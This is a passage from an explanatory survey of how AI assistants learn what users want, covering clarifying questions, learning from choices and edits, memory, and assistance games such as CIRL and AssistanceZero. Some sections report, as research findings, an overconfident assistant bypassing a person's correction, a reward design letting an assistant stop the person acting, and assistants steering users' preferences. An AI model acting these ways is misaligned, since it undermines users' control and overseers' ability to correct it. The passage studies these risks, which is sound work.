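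When researchers removed every detail they could from the questions, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 13 to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark. It stated an assumption in 8 to 33% and gave no sign that anything was missing in 55 to 74%. The other two agents asked in 2% of runs or fewer. Scores for answering the original question fell by 26 to 65%. Citations still supported the reports' claims about as well as before where the researchers checked them, so a user could easily receive a well-sourced report on the wrong question.

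In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed no gap. Agents may notice a gap more often when it is large, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse. The study also didn't compare assuming with asking on the same requests.

A rough rule follows from the example of Paul's note, where the assistant is 60% sure that he wants a brief, the right document is worth 10 and a question costs 1. Suppose the assistant writes the brief, says at the top that it assumed he wanted one, and rewrites it if he objects. If a correction costs him c, this is worth 10 − 0.4c on average, compared with 9 for asking. Assuming is better when c is below 2.5. More generally, it is better when:

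chance of being wrong × cost of correcting the mistake < cost of the question

This holds only if the person notices the assumption. If Paul would notice a wrong assumption half the time, and correcting it lowers the value by 1, then assuming is worth 6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 9 = 7.8, and the assistant should ask instead.

Stating an assumption and going ahead works well when the draft is short or the default is probably what the person wants, especially if they are slow to reply. Asking is better before a long piece of research or an action that nobody can undo, such as emailing a client. An assistant can sometimes make a mistake easier to correct, such as by drafting the email without sending it.

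### Training models to ask

Models may ask too little partly because of how developers train them. In RLHF, annotators usually compare single replies. A question can easily lose to a plausible guess because it contains no answer, even if the conversation would have ended better after the question. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue that in longer collaborations, too, people may like a request for clarification less in the moment and still do better work because of it.

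Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for what happens after it:

1. The model writes a possible reply to a conversation in progress.
2. Another language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The program samples several such continuations.
3. The program scores each whole conversation. It adds points for achieving the goal and for interactivity, which a language model judges, and subtracts points for length.
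4. The average score becomes the reply's reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

The CollabLLM paper trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with the original under a prompt that encouraged questions. With simulated users, one trained version raised the pass rate on coding problems from 11.0% to 13.0% and accuracy on maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%. Similarity to a target document rose from 35.0 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale. Interactivity scores rose by 46% on average, but the training rewarded interactivity directly. Better evidence comes from a study in which 201 paid online workers wrote documents with an assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time.

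A conversation can go well after a question that contributed nothing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, deal with this by comparing asking with not asking from the same point. The program freezes a conversation, keeps the user's hidden goal fixed, and lets the agent continue several times as it normally would. It then returns to the same point, inserts a particular question and its answer, and lets the agent continue again:

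Value of the question = average result after asking − average result without it

If the agent succeeds in every run after asking a question but would have succeeded in three quarters of them without asking, the question's value is 0.25. A small controller learns from these differences to predict the value of each possible question, and the agent itself learns from the individual results. The cycle repeats with the updated agent, because a better agent may use answers more effectively or need them less. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is positive.

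With a small model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On a travel-planning task it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. In judging whether a request was incomplete, it scored 84.0% against 77.5%. Some of its other leads were no larger than the variation between training runs. The researchers also compared two ways of choosing which questions to try during training, and information gain gave lower scores than predicted value in all six settings compared. This supports the earlier point that an informative answer may not improve a decision. On one set of requests with missing information, the trained agent still resolved every missing point in only 35% of cases.

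Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask questions, using a simpler method. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of blockers it found. Precision and recall both improved. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than a checklist for one field.

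### Simulated users

Most of the users in these experiments are simulated by language models, which are unusually good at answering. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench replies at once and always has the right detail. The simulated user in PersonaCUABench has a complete checklist of what would satisfy it. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which 451 people took over the role of the simulated customers in an existing benchmark. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start.

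This probably makes asking look more useful than it would be in an office. Paul may take three hours to reply, answer only half the question, or misread it. In the earlier example, unreliable answers cut the value of asking him from 9 to 7. He may also find a fifth question irritating, and few of these scores would reflect that. His preferences may be less settled than a simulated user's.

Simulated satisfaction is also only a rough guide. Two human annotators in PersonaCUABench gave the same rating out of five as the simulated user in about 37% of cases, although they were within one point in nearly 80%. CollabLLM is the main exception to the reliance on simulation, since 201 people tested it, but they worked alone on a writing task. CLEAT would be hard to train on real people because it needs the same person to go through the same moment several times, with and without the question.

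## Are people better at saying what they want or at showing it?

Ruth may find it easier to pick the better of two drafts than to explain what makes a draft good. An assistant working with her therefore has to decide how much to rely on her explanations and how much on her choices.

A statement can be precise, and it can cover situations that haven't come up yet. Suppose a summary could have any of five lengths, which gives 120 possible rankings. If Ruth says that shorter is always better, she picks out one of the 120 in one sentence, and the assistant also knows what she would think of a sixth length. If she instead chooses the one-page version over the two-page version, 60 rankings still fit her choice. Even if her choices were perfectly reliable, the assistant could need seven of them to find the right ranking.

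But the statement also has to be right, so Ruth must notice what drives her judgements, put it into words and think of the exceptions. Choosing between two drafts takes much less effort, and a consideration can affect her choice even if she could never have named it.

### A test with lotteries

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's written instructions with their choices as evidence of what they want, in an online experiment with 267 subjects. Each subject made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They could see their earlier choices as they wrote, and their bonus could depend on what the agent picked. Afterwards they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a subject's original choices and another copy the same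 subject's instructions, and asked both to predict the new choices.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two choices from easy problems | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 74% and 71% is statistically reliable but small. Over 13 problems, it is the difference between about 9.6 and 9.2 correct predictions. An agent that knew nothing about the subject would get about 8.5.

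Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder problems or from a set designed to detect departures from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Choices on the easy problems revealed little because one lottery was clearly better and almost everyone picked it.

The written instructions seem to have fallen short because people left things out. When Claude wrote instructions from a subject's choices, they worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the subjects' own. Written instructions can therefore convey the information, but how well they work depends on the writer. Instructions by GPT-5.4 reached only 71%, the same as the subjects' own.

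People with more complicated preferences had more trouble describing them. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under expected utility theory the preference shouldn't change. Ellis and Huang gave each subject four chances to make this general kind of reversal. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for predictions from instructions and 2.6 points for predictions from choices. For subjects who made no reversals, the two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy.

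The results also varied a good deal between subjects. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects could not tell which method worked better for them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom one agent was better picked it, which is not significantly more than chance. Most did pick the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that they misjudged which agent was better.

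An assistant will usually have both kinds of evidence, and in this experiment the two led to different predictions about a quarter of the time. Given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A team that switches models could therefore also change how much weight its written instructions get.

### From lotteries to office work

Lotteries are close to ideal for learning from choices. Each subject saw every possible outcome with its probability, and the new problems closely resembled the old ones. At work, Ruth rarely sees every version of a report she could have had. The lotteries also barely tested the main advantage of a statement, which is that it can cover a new kind of situation. Deniz can state his rule against sending unchecked figures in one sentence, but his past choices would reveal nothing about it if nobody had ever tried to send any.

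Ellis and Huang's measure of success also favours choices, because it is based on people's later choices. If someone describes how they would like to choose and then doesn't choose that way, the description counts as wrong. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's statements and choices differ, for instance because they give in to short-term temptation, it may be unclear which reflects their true preferences.

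On the other hand, the subjects had better conditions for writing instructions than most office workers. They had a financial incentive, at least a minute to write, and a record of their own choices in front of them. Attitudes to risk are probably harder to put into words than a page limit, but a colleague typing a request between meetings will leave things out too. The experiment is a good reason to collect a few well-chosen comparisons when the same kind of decision keeps coming up. It doesn't justify overriding an instruction, which may have authority regardless of how well it describes what the person wants.

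In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI help them write. The emails varied in urgency, effort, importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Participants then ranked these four factors. On average they ranked urgency first, but it had almost no correlation with their choices, while effort had a correlation of about 0.6. Weighting the factors by people's stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour.

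Lai and colleagues conclude that relying on what users say about themselves misleads designers, but the evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. When asked, participants ranked urgency only slightly above effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. They also tended to want help with urgent emails if the emails were routine and to avoid it otherwise. That pattern wasn't statistically significant, but if it is real, urgency could strongly affect whether people want help and still show no overall correlation with it. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55.2% of the time, so none of the three rules predicted people well.

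### Learning from edits

People correct an assistant's drafts anyway, so their edits provide evidence of their preferences without any extra questions. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents CIPHER, a system that learns from these edits. When a user makes more than a trivial edit, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". The system stores this description with a record of the kind of document it came from. For each new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions. The user can read and correct the descriptions.

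Over 200 documents with a simulated user, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The simulated user wanted different styles for different kinds of document, just as Deniz may want a table of sources in every client report but not in a note about lunch. Two simpler methods ignored these differences and learned a single preference for everything, which led to 20 to 35% more editing of summaries than no learning at all.

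Real people were harder to learn from than simulated users. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two simplified methods of learning from edits. One showed the model a user's five most recent drafts with the edited versions, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. With simulated users, a single edit was enough for both methods to do better than no learning. With 30 real people, who each revised ten summaries for children or busy managers, only the running list brought a significant improvement.

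Even that result is doubtful. The study measured how closely each draft resembled the edited version, which can't distinguish a satisfied editor from a tired one who changes little. All eight people in the running-list group seem to have simply cut sentences, and their work showed signs of fatigue. Some of the inferred preferences were also useless. In one case the model correctly recorded that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but not its length before or after, and later summaries were no shorter.

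Edits leave out much of what people want. An existing draft can anchor people, so they change it until it is acceptable instead of writing what they would have liked best. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) simulates users who fix only some of the things they dislike in each draft, and finds that a system learns more slowly from them. In the experiments in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers had to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected.

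When someone leaves an assistant's draft unedited, that is only weak evidence that they like it. Suppose Paul leaves 95% of the drafts he likes unedited, but also 60% of the ones he dislikes, and the assistant initially thinks he is equally likely to like or dislike a new draft. If he doesn't edit it, the probability that he likes it rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. If he does edit it, the probability that he dislikes it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. An assistant that treats an edit and the lack of one as equally strong evidence will gradually become confident about preferences that Paul never expressed.

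### Remembering across sessions

Corrections are more useful if people don't have to repeat them. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 simulated users. Each user had three preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as putting the key points at the end of a reply. They each worked with the assistant on 20 consecutive problems from each of five test sets. If a reply violated a preference, the user objected and made no progress on that turn. After each session, the assistant wrote down what it had learned about the user, and it received these notes at the start of the next session.

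| Model | Problems solved, no memory | With memory | Objections per session, no memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | 2.98 | 1.96 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 45.5% | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | 2.67 | 2.62 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, objections fell fastest over the first five sessions. Qwen-2.5-7B did slightly worse with memory, apparently because its notes were poor. After Mehri and colleagues trained it to write notes that covered everything the user had objected to, its success rate rose to 39.6%.

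Part of the benefit comes from the simulation's design, since the simulated users could not use help in the wrong style. A study with 19 people avoids this problem. They had three sessions with an assistant that had memory and three with one that did not. By the third session, their coding conversations had a median of 6 turns with memory and 10 without. Where the sessions mixed writing, maths and coding, the medians were 4 and 8. However, the participants were acting out preferences from a list. They also found that memory helped less across different types of task, and that a remembered preference had less effect than one they restated during the session.

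This is mostly evidence about stated preferences, even though the assistant learns over time. The simulated users said outright what was wrong, so the assistant only had to remember it. Paul may fix the formatting himself without saying anything, and the assistant would then have to infer his preference from the edit.

### When there is no preference yet

Asking Paul whether the client report should use average or median savings won't help if he doesn't know the difference. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that assistants wrongly treat everyone as an expert who already has preferences and only needs the right question. Its model, CoPref, describes users who form their preferences during the conversation. CoPref borrows a classification from the economics of information that sorts product features by what people need before they can judge them.

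| Type of feature | What the person needs first | What the assistant can do | Example in a client report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Ask a question | Page limit |
| Experience | To see real options | Show examples | Style of the charts |
| Credence | Technical knowledge | Explain | Average or median savings |

At any point, the user in the model has preferences about only some of the features that could matter to them. The assistant can add a feature to this set by taking the right action. When the assistant recommends options at the end, the user can judge them only on the features in the set. If two options differ only in other features, the user has to guess.

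The researchers tested these ideas with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question directly, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. They also differed in which features they asked for help with, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of things that need explaining.

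A preference counts as "unlocked" in the study if the participant then wrote anything down. Some people may have written something only because the question came up a second time, and the study doesn't show whether they would give the same answer a week later.

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which an assistant helps simulated CoPref users find clothes, films or books. The two talk for up to five turns, the assistant recommends five items, and the user picks one. They succeed if the user picks the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time with CoPref users. No model exceeded 56% with these users in any of the three product categories.

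Part of that fall comes from missing information, and the rest comes from users having to construct their preferences. GPT-5.2 scored 27.7% with CoPref users and 57.0% with users who started out just as vague but could answer any question. All five models asked questions and showed examples, but none gave a technical explanation without being asked, even though their instructions included a summary of the theory. Their examples also often added little to the features the user had already mentioned. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini's item descriptions with complete ones raised its success rate from 36% to 46%.

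The exact scores depend on some odd details of the benchmark. It sorts features by type using statistics from purchase histories, so it treats a book's author as a credence feature for every user, even though most readers could name a favourite author without a technical explanation. In other respects, CoPref users are easier to work with than real people, because a single example or explanation is always enough for them and they never change their minds.

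### Teaching and steering

An assistant that helps someone form a preference has some influence over what it is. It could tell Paul that a few very large customers pull the average up, show him both figures and ask which he wants. Or it could mention only the drawbacks of the average. He would probably state a preference either way, and both conversations would count as successes by the sweater study's standard.

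CoShop can't distinguish the two cases either, because it derives each user's preferences from the target item. The assistant can help the user become aware of a preference, but the design prevents it from steering the user toward a different one. The users therefore discover their preferences more than they construct them.

Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation*, propose that people and AI systems work out a project's goal together, and acknowledge that this could allow manipulation. They suggest that the person's preferences should prevail in any conflict, that the system should clearly announce every change to the goal, and that a second system could check that it does. These rules would protect the goals Paul already has, but they would help him less when he has no view yet, because the assistant's suggestions could not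 conflict with a preference he hasn't formed.

In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) considers the objection that such advisers could manipulate their users under unequal power. He replies that his design should rule out interference by third parties if developers honour it. But an assistant could sway Paul without any third party, just by the order in which it shows him two charts. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, treat the way preferences develop as something to govern directly, which takes the influence seriously but requires somebody to decide which developments are good.

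A reasonable test for telling teaching from steering is whether the person would keep the preference after learning how they came to have it. Teaching passes because it relies on true and relevant information about all the serious options. Steering usually depends on something the person didn't notice or didn't know. A developer can check for steering by changing the order of the examples or having a different model write the explanation. If Paul's answer changes with the order, the assistant hasn't found a stable preference and shouldn't record one.

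An assistant can never completely separate learning people's preferences from influencing them. CoShop's clothing catalogue has 77 features, far too many to discuss in five turns. Even a fair assistant has to choose which ones to raise, and people will probably give those more weight.

### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are an incomplete account of what people value, however well a system learns them. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out why. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or helpfulness, and a system that doesn't know these can't reliably extend a preference to new cases in ways the person would endorse. When Deniz restores the table of sources, it might be because he likes tables, wants a longer report or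 wants readers to be able to trace the figures. Only the last reason suggests that he would also object to a chart with no source.

They also deny that people can always rank their options. Suppose a junior colleague's error put a wrong figure in last year's report, and Deniz must decide whether to name the colleague to the client. Openness favors naming the colleague, loyalty favors not doing so, and he can't say which option is better. If he were simply indifferent, a slight improvement to one option, such as a more understanding client, would make him prefer it. If he still can't choose, no utility function fits his preferences, because two options with equal utility would become unequal after the improvement.

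Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as they can, and then decides. They conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than match its user's preferences, which change over time and conflict between contexts. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, finds that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

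One reply is that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself concedes that in narrow settings, such as planning a trip or buying groceries, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, and a single score can represent the result well enough. Much of a shared assistant's work is like this. Ruth can weigh length against detail without a moral dilemma, and a utility function that predicts her choices will serve her well.

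Evidence about reasons is also no easier to get than evidence about preferences. The assistant still has to learn reasons from what people say and do, and people can be wrong about their own, as the participants who overrated urgency may have been. Still, if the assistant asks Deniz why he restored the table and he says that an earlier client disputed the figures, it learns something that would take many more edits to work out. It can then check his explanation against what he does with the next chart.

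## How can a system learn a person's goal while working beside them?

Deniz rarely explains what he is doing. He restores a table, moves a paragraph and opens last year's figures while the assistant works on the same report. Each action gets some of the work done and is also evidence about the report he wants to produce. An assistance game is a mathematical model of this situation.

### From hidden goals to a shared game

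Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named an early version of the model the hidden-goal Markov decision process. The person has a goal, such as cooking a particular dish, that comes from a known list. They take turns with an assistant that can see everything except the goal and can choose to do nothing. The person chooses actions with fixed probabilities that depend on the situation and the goal.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea on 12 graduate students. In one game, the students cooked one of eight dishes while the assistant opened cupboards and fetched, mixed or heated ingredients. It could not pour them, because pouring can't be undone. With its help, students needed 64% fewer actions on average than the minimum for doing the job alone. A more cautious version, which tended to wait until it was nearly sure of the dish, reduced actions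 by 54%.

In this model the person is part of the environment and has no reason to make their goal clear. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the person into a second player, who can choose moves partly to teach the assistant. Researchers now usually call the result an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states s, such as the possible versions of the report;
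- a set of actions for the person (aH) and another for the assistant (aR);
- a rule giving the probability of each next state after a pair of actions;
- reward parameters θ, which describe the goal and which only the person can see;
- a reward function R(s, aH, aR; θ), which gives both players the same reward;
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

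A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy πH can depend on θ, but the assistant's policy πR can depend only on the states and actions so far. Together they determine the joint return:

J(πH, πR) = expected value of Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s, aH, aR; θ), summed over the steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on

The best pair of policies is the one with the highest joint return. Since the reward is the person's, the assistant has no separate interest to pursue. It also doesn't adopt the person's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that learns somebody wants coffee should help them get it without wanting coffee itself. With several principals there would be several θs, and the players would no longer share one reward.

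### Watching one move

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first, the robot knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the robot had to act immediately, it should make 50 of each, which is worth 50. Making 90 of one kind would be worth only 45 on average, because the robot would often pick the wrong kind.

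Suppose the robot first watches the person make two paperclips. A person who ignores the robot does this whenever θ is above 0.5, so the robot can rule out the lower half of the range, and its average estimate of θ rises to 0.75. Making 90 paperclips is now worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average, so the robot does that.

The person can do better still by considering what the robot will conclude from her choice. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own move but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

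| What happens | Person's items | Robot's items | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts without watching | 1.50 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| Robot watches a person who ignores it | 1.50 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| Robot watches a person who teaches it | 1.49 | 67.8 | 69.3 |

Nearly all the gain here comes from the robot watching the person. Deliberate teaching by the person helps only when their preferences are close to balanced, though it can matter more in longer tasks. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared demonstrations that went straight to the best location with demonstrations designed to teach, which also visited other good locations. A robot that learned from the teaching demonstrations lost less reward afterwards. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to act less efficiently than they could in order to communicate.

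### Asking, waiting and accepting correction

An assistant in such a game can learn to ask questions without being programmed to. Asking a question may slightly reduce the reward now but lead to better moves later, so a good policy includes a question whenever its value of information is high enough. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites an experiment in which neural networks trained on an assistance game learned on their own to seek information and answer questions.

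Waiting can help for the same reason, and so can keeping options open. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses a game in which the assistant learns the true reward function after a delay. Until then, the best policy balances expected reward against the ability to do well under many possible reward functions. If the assistant doesn't yet know whether Deniz will keep a section, it can shorten a copy and leave the original alone.

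Under certain conditions, uncertainty about what a person wants also gives an assistant a reason to accept correction. Suppose the assistant is about to email the report and estimates a 60% chance that Deniz wants it sent. Sending it is worth 8 if he does and −10 if he doesn't, so the expected value of sending it at once is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 = 0.8. If the assistant first lets him stop it, and he always makes the right call, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 because no unwanted email is sent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes this result for a robot with an off-switch. The robot can have a reason to leave the switch working if it is uncertain what the person wants and treats a decision to switch it off as evidence about that.

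This reason weakens as the assistant becomes more confident. Suppose Deniz chooses wrongly 20% of the time. If the assistant is 60% sure that he wants the email sent, letting him decide is worth about 3.0, and sending it at once is worth 0.8. At 95%, letting him decide is worth about 6.0, but sending it at once is worth 7.1. An assistant that is 95% sure for bad reasons would bypass the person who could have corrected it.

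In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show how easily a system can reach this point. In their example, a person and a robot are building a small structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. In design A both new blocks go at the side, and in design B one goes at the side and the other on top.

Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially gives A a probability of only 0.2. The person places a block at the side. Someone working alone would always start there when building A, but only half the time when building B, because B's blocks can go in either order. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.33. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong design. If the person had started on top, the probability of A would have fallen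 to zero. Whenever the robot starts with a probability below one third for A, the person has no move that leads to A.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves with the robot's reaction in mind. Somebody who wants B loses nothing by starting on top, so the side move can signal A. The robot then identifies the right goal whatever probability it first gave each one. They prove that this works in games where every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling.

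It also depends on people using the signals. Someone who wants B but starts at the side out of habit would get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot still responds more to people's actions, which gives people more control over the outcome.

### Treating the person as part of the environment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, the model that Boutilier used to plan interviews. However, their proof assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance, and Deniz is a person who can't be programmed to follow a chosen policy.

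Developers therefore usually fix πH. They choose a human model that gives the probability of each of his actions, and then look for the assistant policy that works best with it. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssistanceZero*, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is also a partially observable decision problem. Deniz's responses become part of how the environment behaves, θ is the hidden part, and his actions are evidence about it. After each action the assistant updates its probabilities:

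New P(θ) ∝ πH(aH given s and θ) × old P(θ)

The problem is still very hard to solve exactly. Fern and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, it is as hard as planning with hidden information in general, even when the result of every action is predictable.

One common shortcut is to choose the action with the best expected result across the possible goals, assuming that the person's actual goal will become clear right afterwards. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares this with pursuing one goal picked at random according to its probability. The shortcut was safer when the quickest route to one goal would have made another unreachable, because it kept both within reach. But in the one problem where the system inferred the goal wrongly, the shortcut failed, while picking at random sometimes helped. An assistant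 using the shortcut also has no reason to spend time asking a question, since it assumes it will soon learn the answer anyway.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to conversation. The user can correct the assistant after it acts, or end the conversation. To make the test more realistic, the assistant's model of the user differs from the simulator that plays the user.

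### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier ones had fewer than 20. In it, a person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft. The building space has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each can hold one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house, which is θ. The pair earns 1 point for placing or breaking a block if that brings the building closer to the plan, and loses 1 point if it does the opposite.

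They first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method of learning by trial and error, but it learned to do almost nothing. Its rewards also depended on what the simulated person did, so they were a very noisy signal about its own actions. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking a block usually lost points. Once the assistant stopped building, it could no longer discover when building would help.

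Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it somewhat more active. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change is dangerous, because the assistant could gain reward by doing the work itself and preventing the person from acting.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move, but an assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will earn points. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs: promising moves for the assistant, the expected future reward, the person's next action, and the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house. It chooses a move as follows:

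1. The search picks a possible move for the assistant, favouring moves that have done well in the search so far or that the network considers promising.
2. It samples the person's response from the network's predictions.
3. It calculates the expected reward from the predicted house. If a block has an 80% chance of being right, placing it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points.
4. It continues until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, estimates the future reward from there, and uses the total to update its scores for the moves that led to it.
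5. After many repetitions, it favours the moves that the search tried most often.

During training, the program has access to the real plan and what the simulated person did, so it can correct both kinds of prediction. It also trains the network to suggest the moves the search favored.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants over 1,000 sessions on houses that were not in the training data, with a simulated person who imitated human players:

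| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory of earlier steps | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did equally well when it chose moves directly, without search, so the search was useful mainly for training it.

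Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers first train a chatbot on good answers. With a more realistic simulated person, AssistanceZero reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179, while the imitating assistant reduced them only to 241. However, the imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. They didn't test full RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge a single step, such as moving left, in isolation.

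### Sixteen real players

In the study with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying orders. None of the helpers could see the plan, and the participants didn't know which helper they had.

| Helper | Average helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
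|---|---|
| Assistant trained to imitate an expert | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. When the participant broke one of the extra blocks, an ordinary move in the game, the assistant inferred that the others were also unwanted and broke them.

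The sample is small, but the participants were real people, and the assistant had trained only with simulated ones. The task suits the method unusually well, though, because every block is either right or wrong, the plan never changes, and thousands of training sessions are easy to run. A client report has no such complete plan, and Deniz may work out what he wants while writing it.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. Messages would be the moves, a written task description would be θ, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation completed the task. CollabLLM already has much of this structure, since it rewards replies for how well the rest of a simulated conversation goes.

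### Why the human model matters so much

An assistant trained with one partner may do badly with a different one. Micah Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook in a shared kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored highly with those copies but coordinated poorly with people. Two copies can settle into habits that a new partner doesn't share, such as always walking round the kitchen in the same direction. Agents trained with a model that imitated human players worked better with people.

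In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with a varied group of artificial partners, including some that had not finished learning. The agent was trained without data from human players, yet it worked better with people than an agent trained with a model of human players. Training with varied partners prevents an agent from relying on the habits of any one of them.

The other approach is to make the human model more realistic. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models with the recordings. Prediction error in this table is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actions people took.

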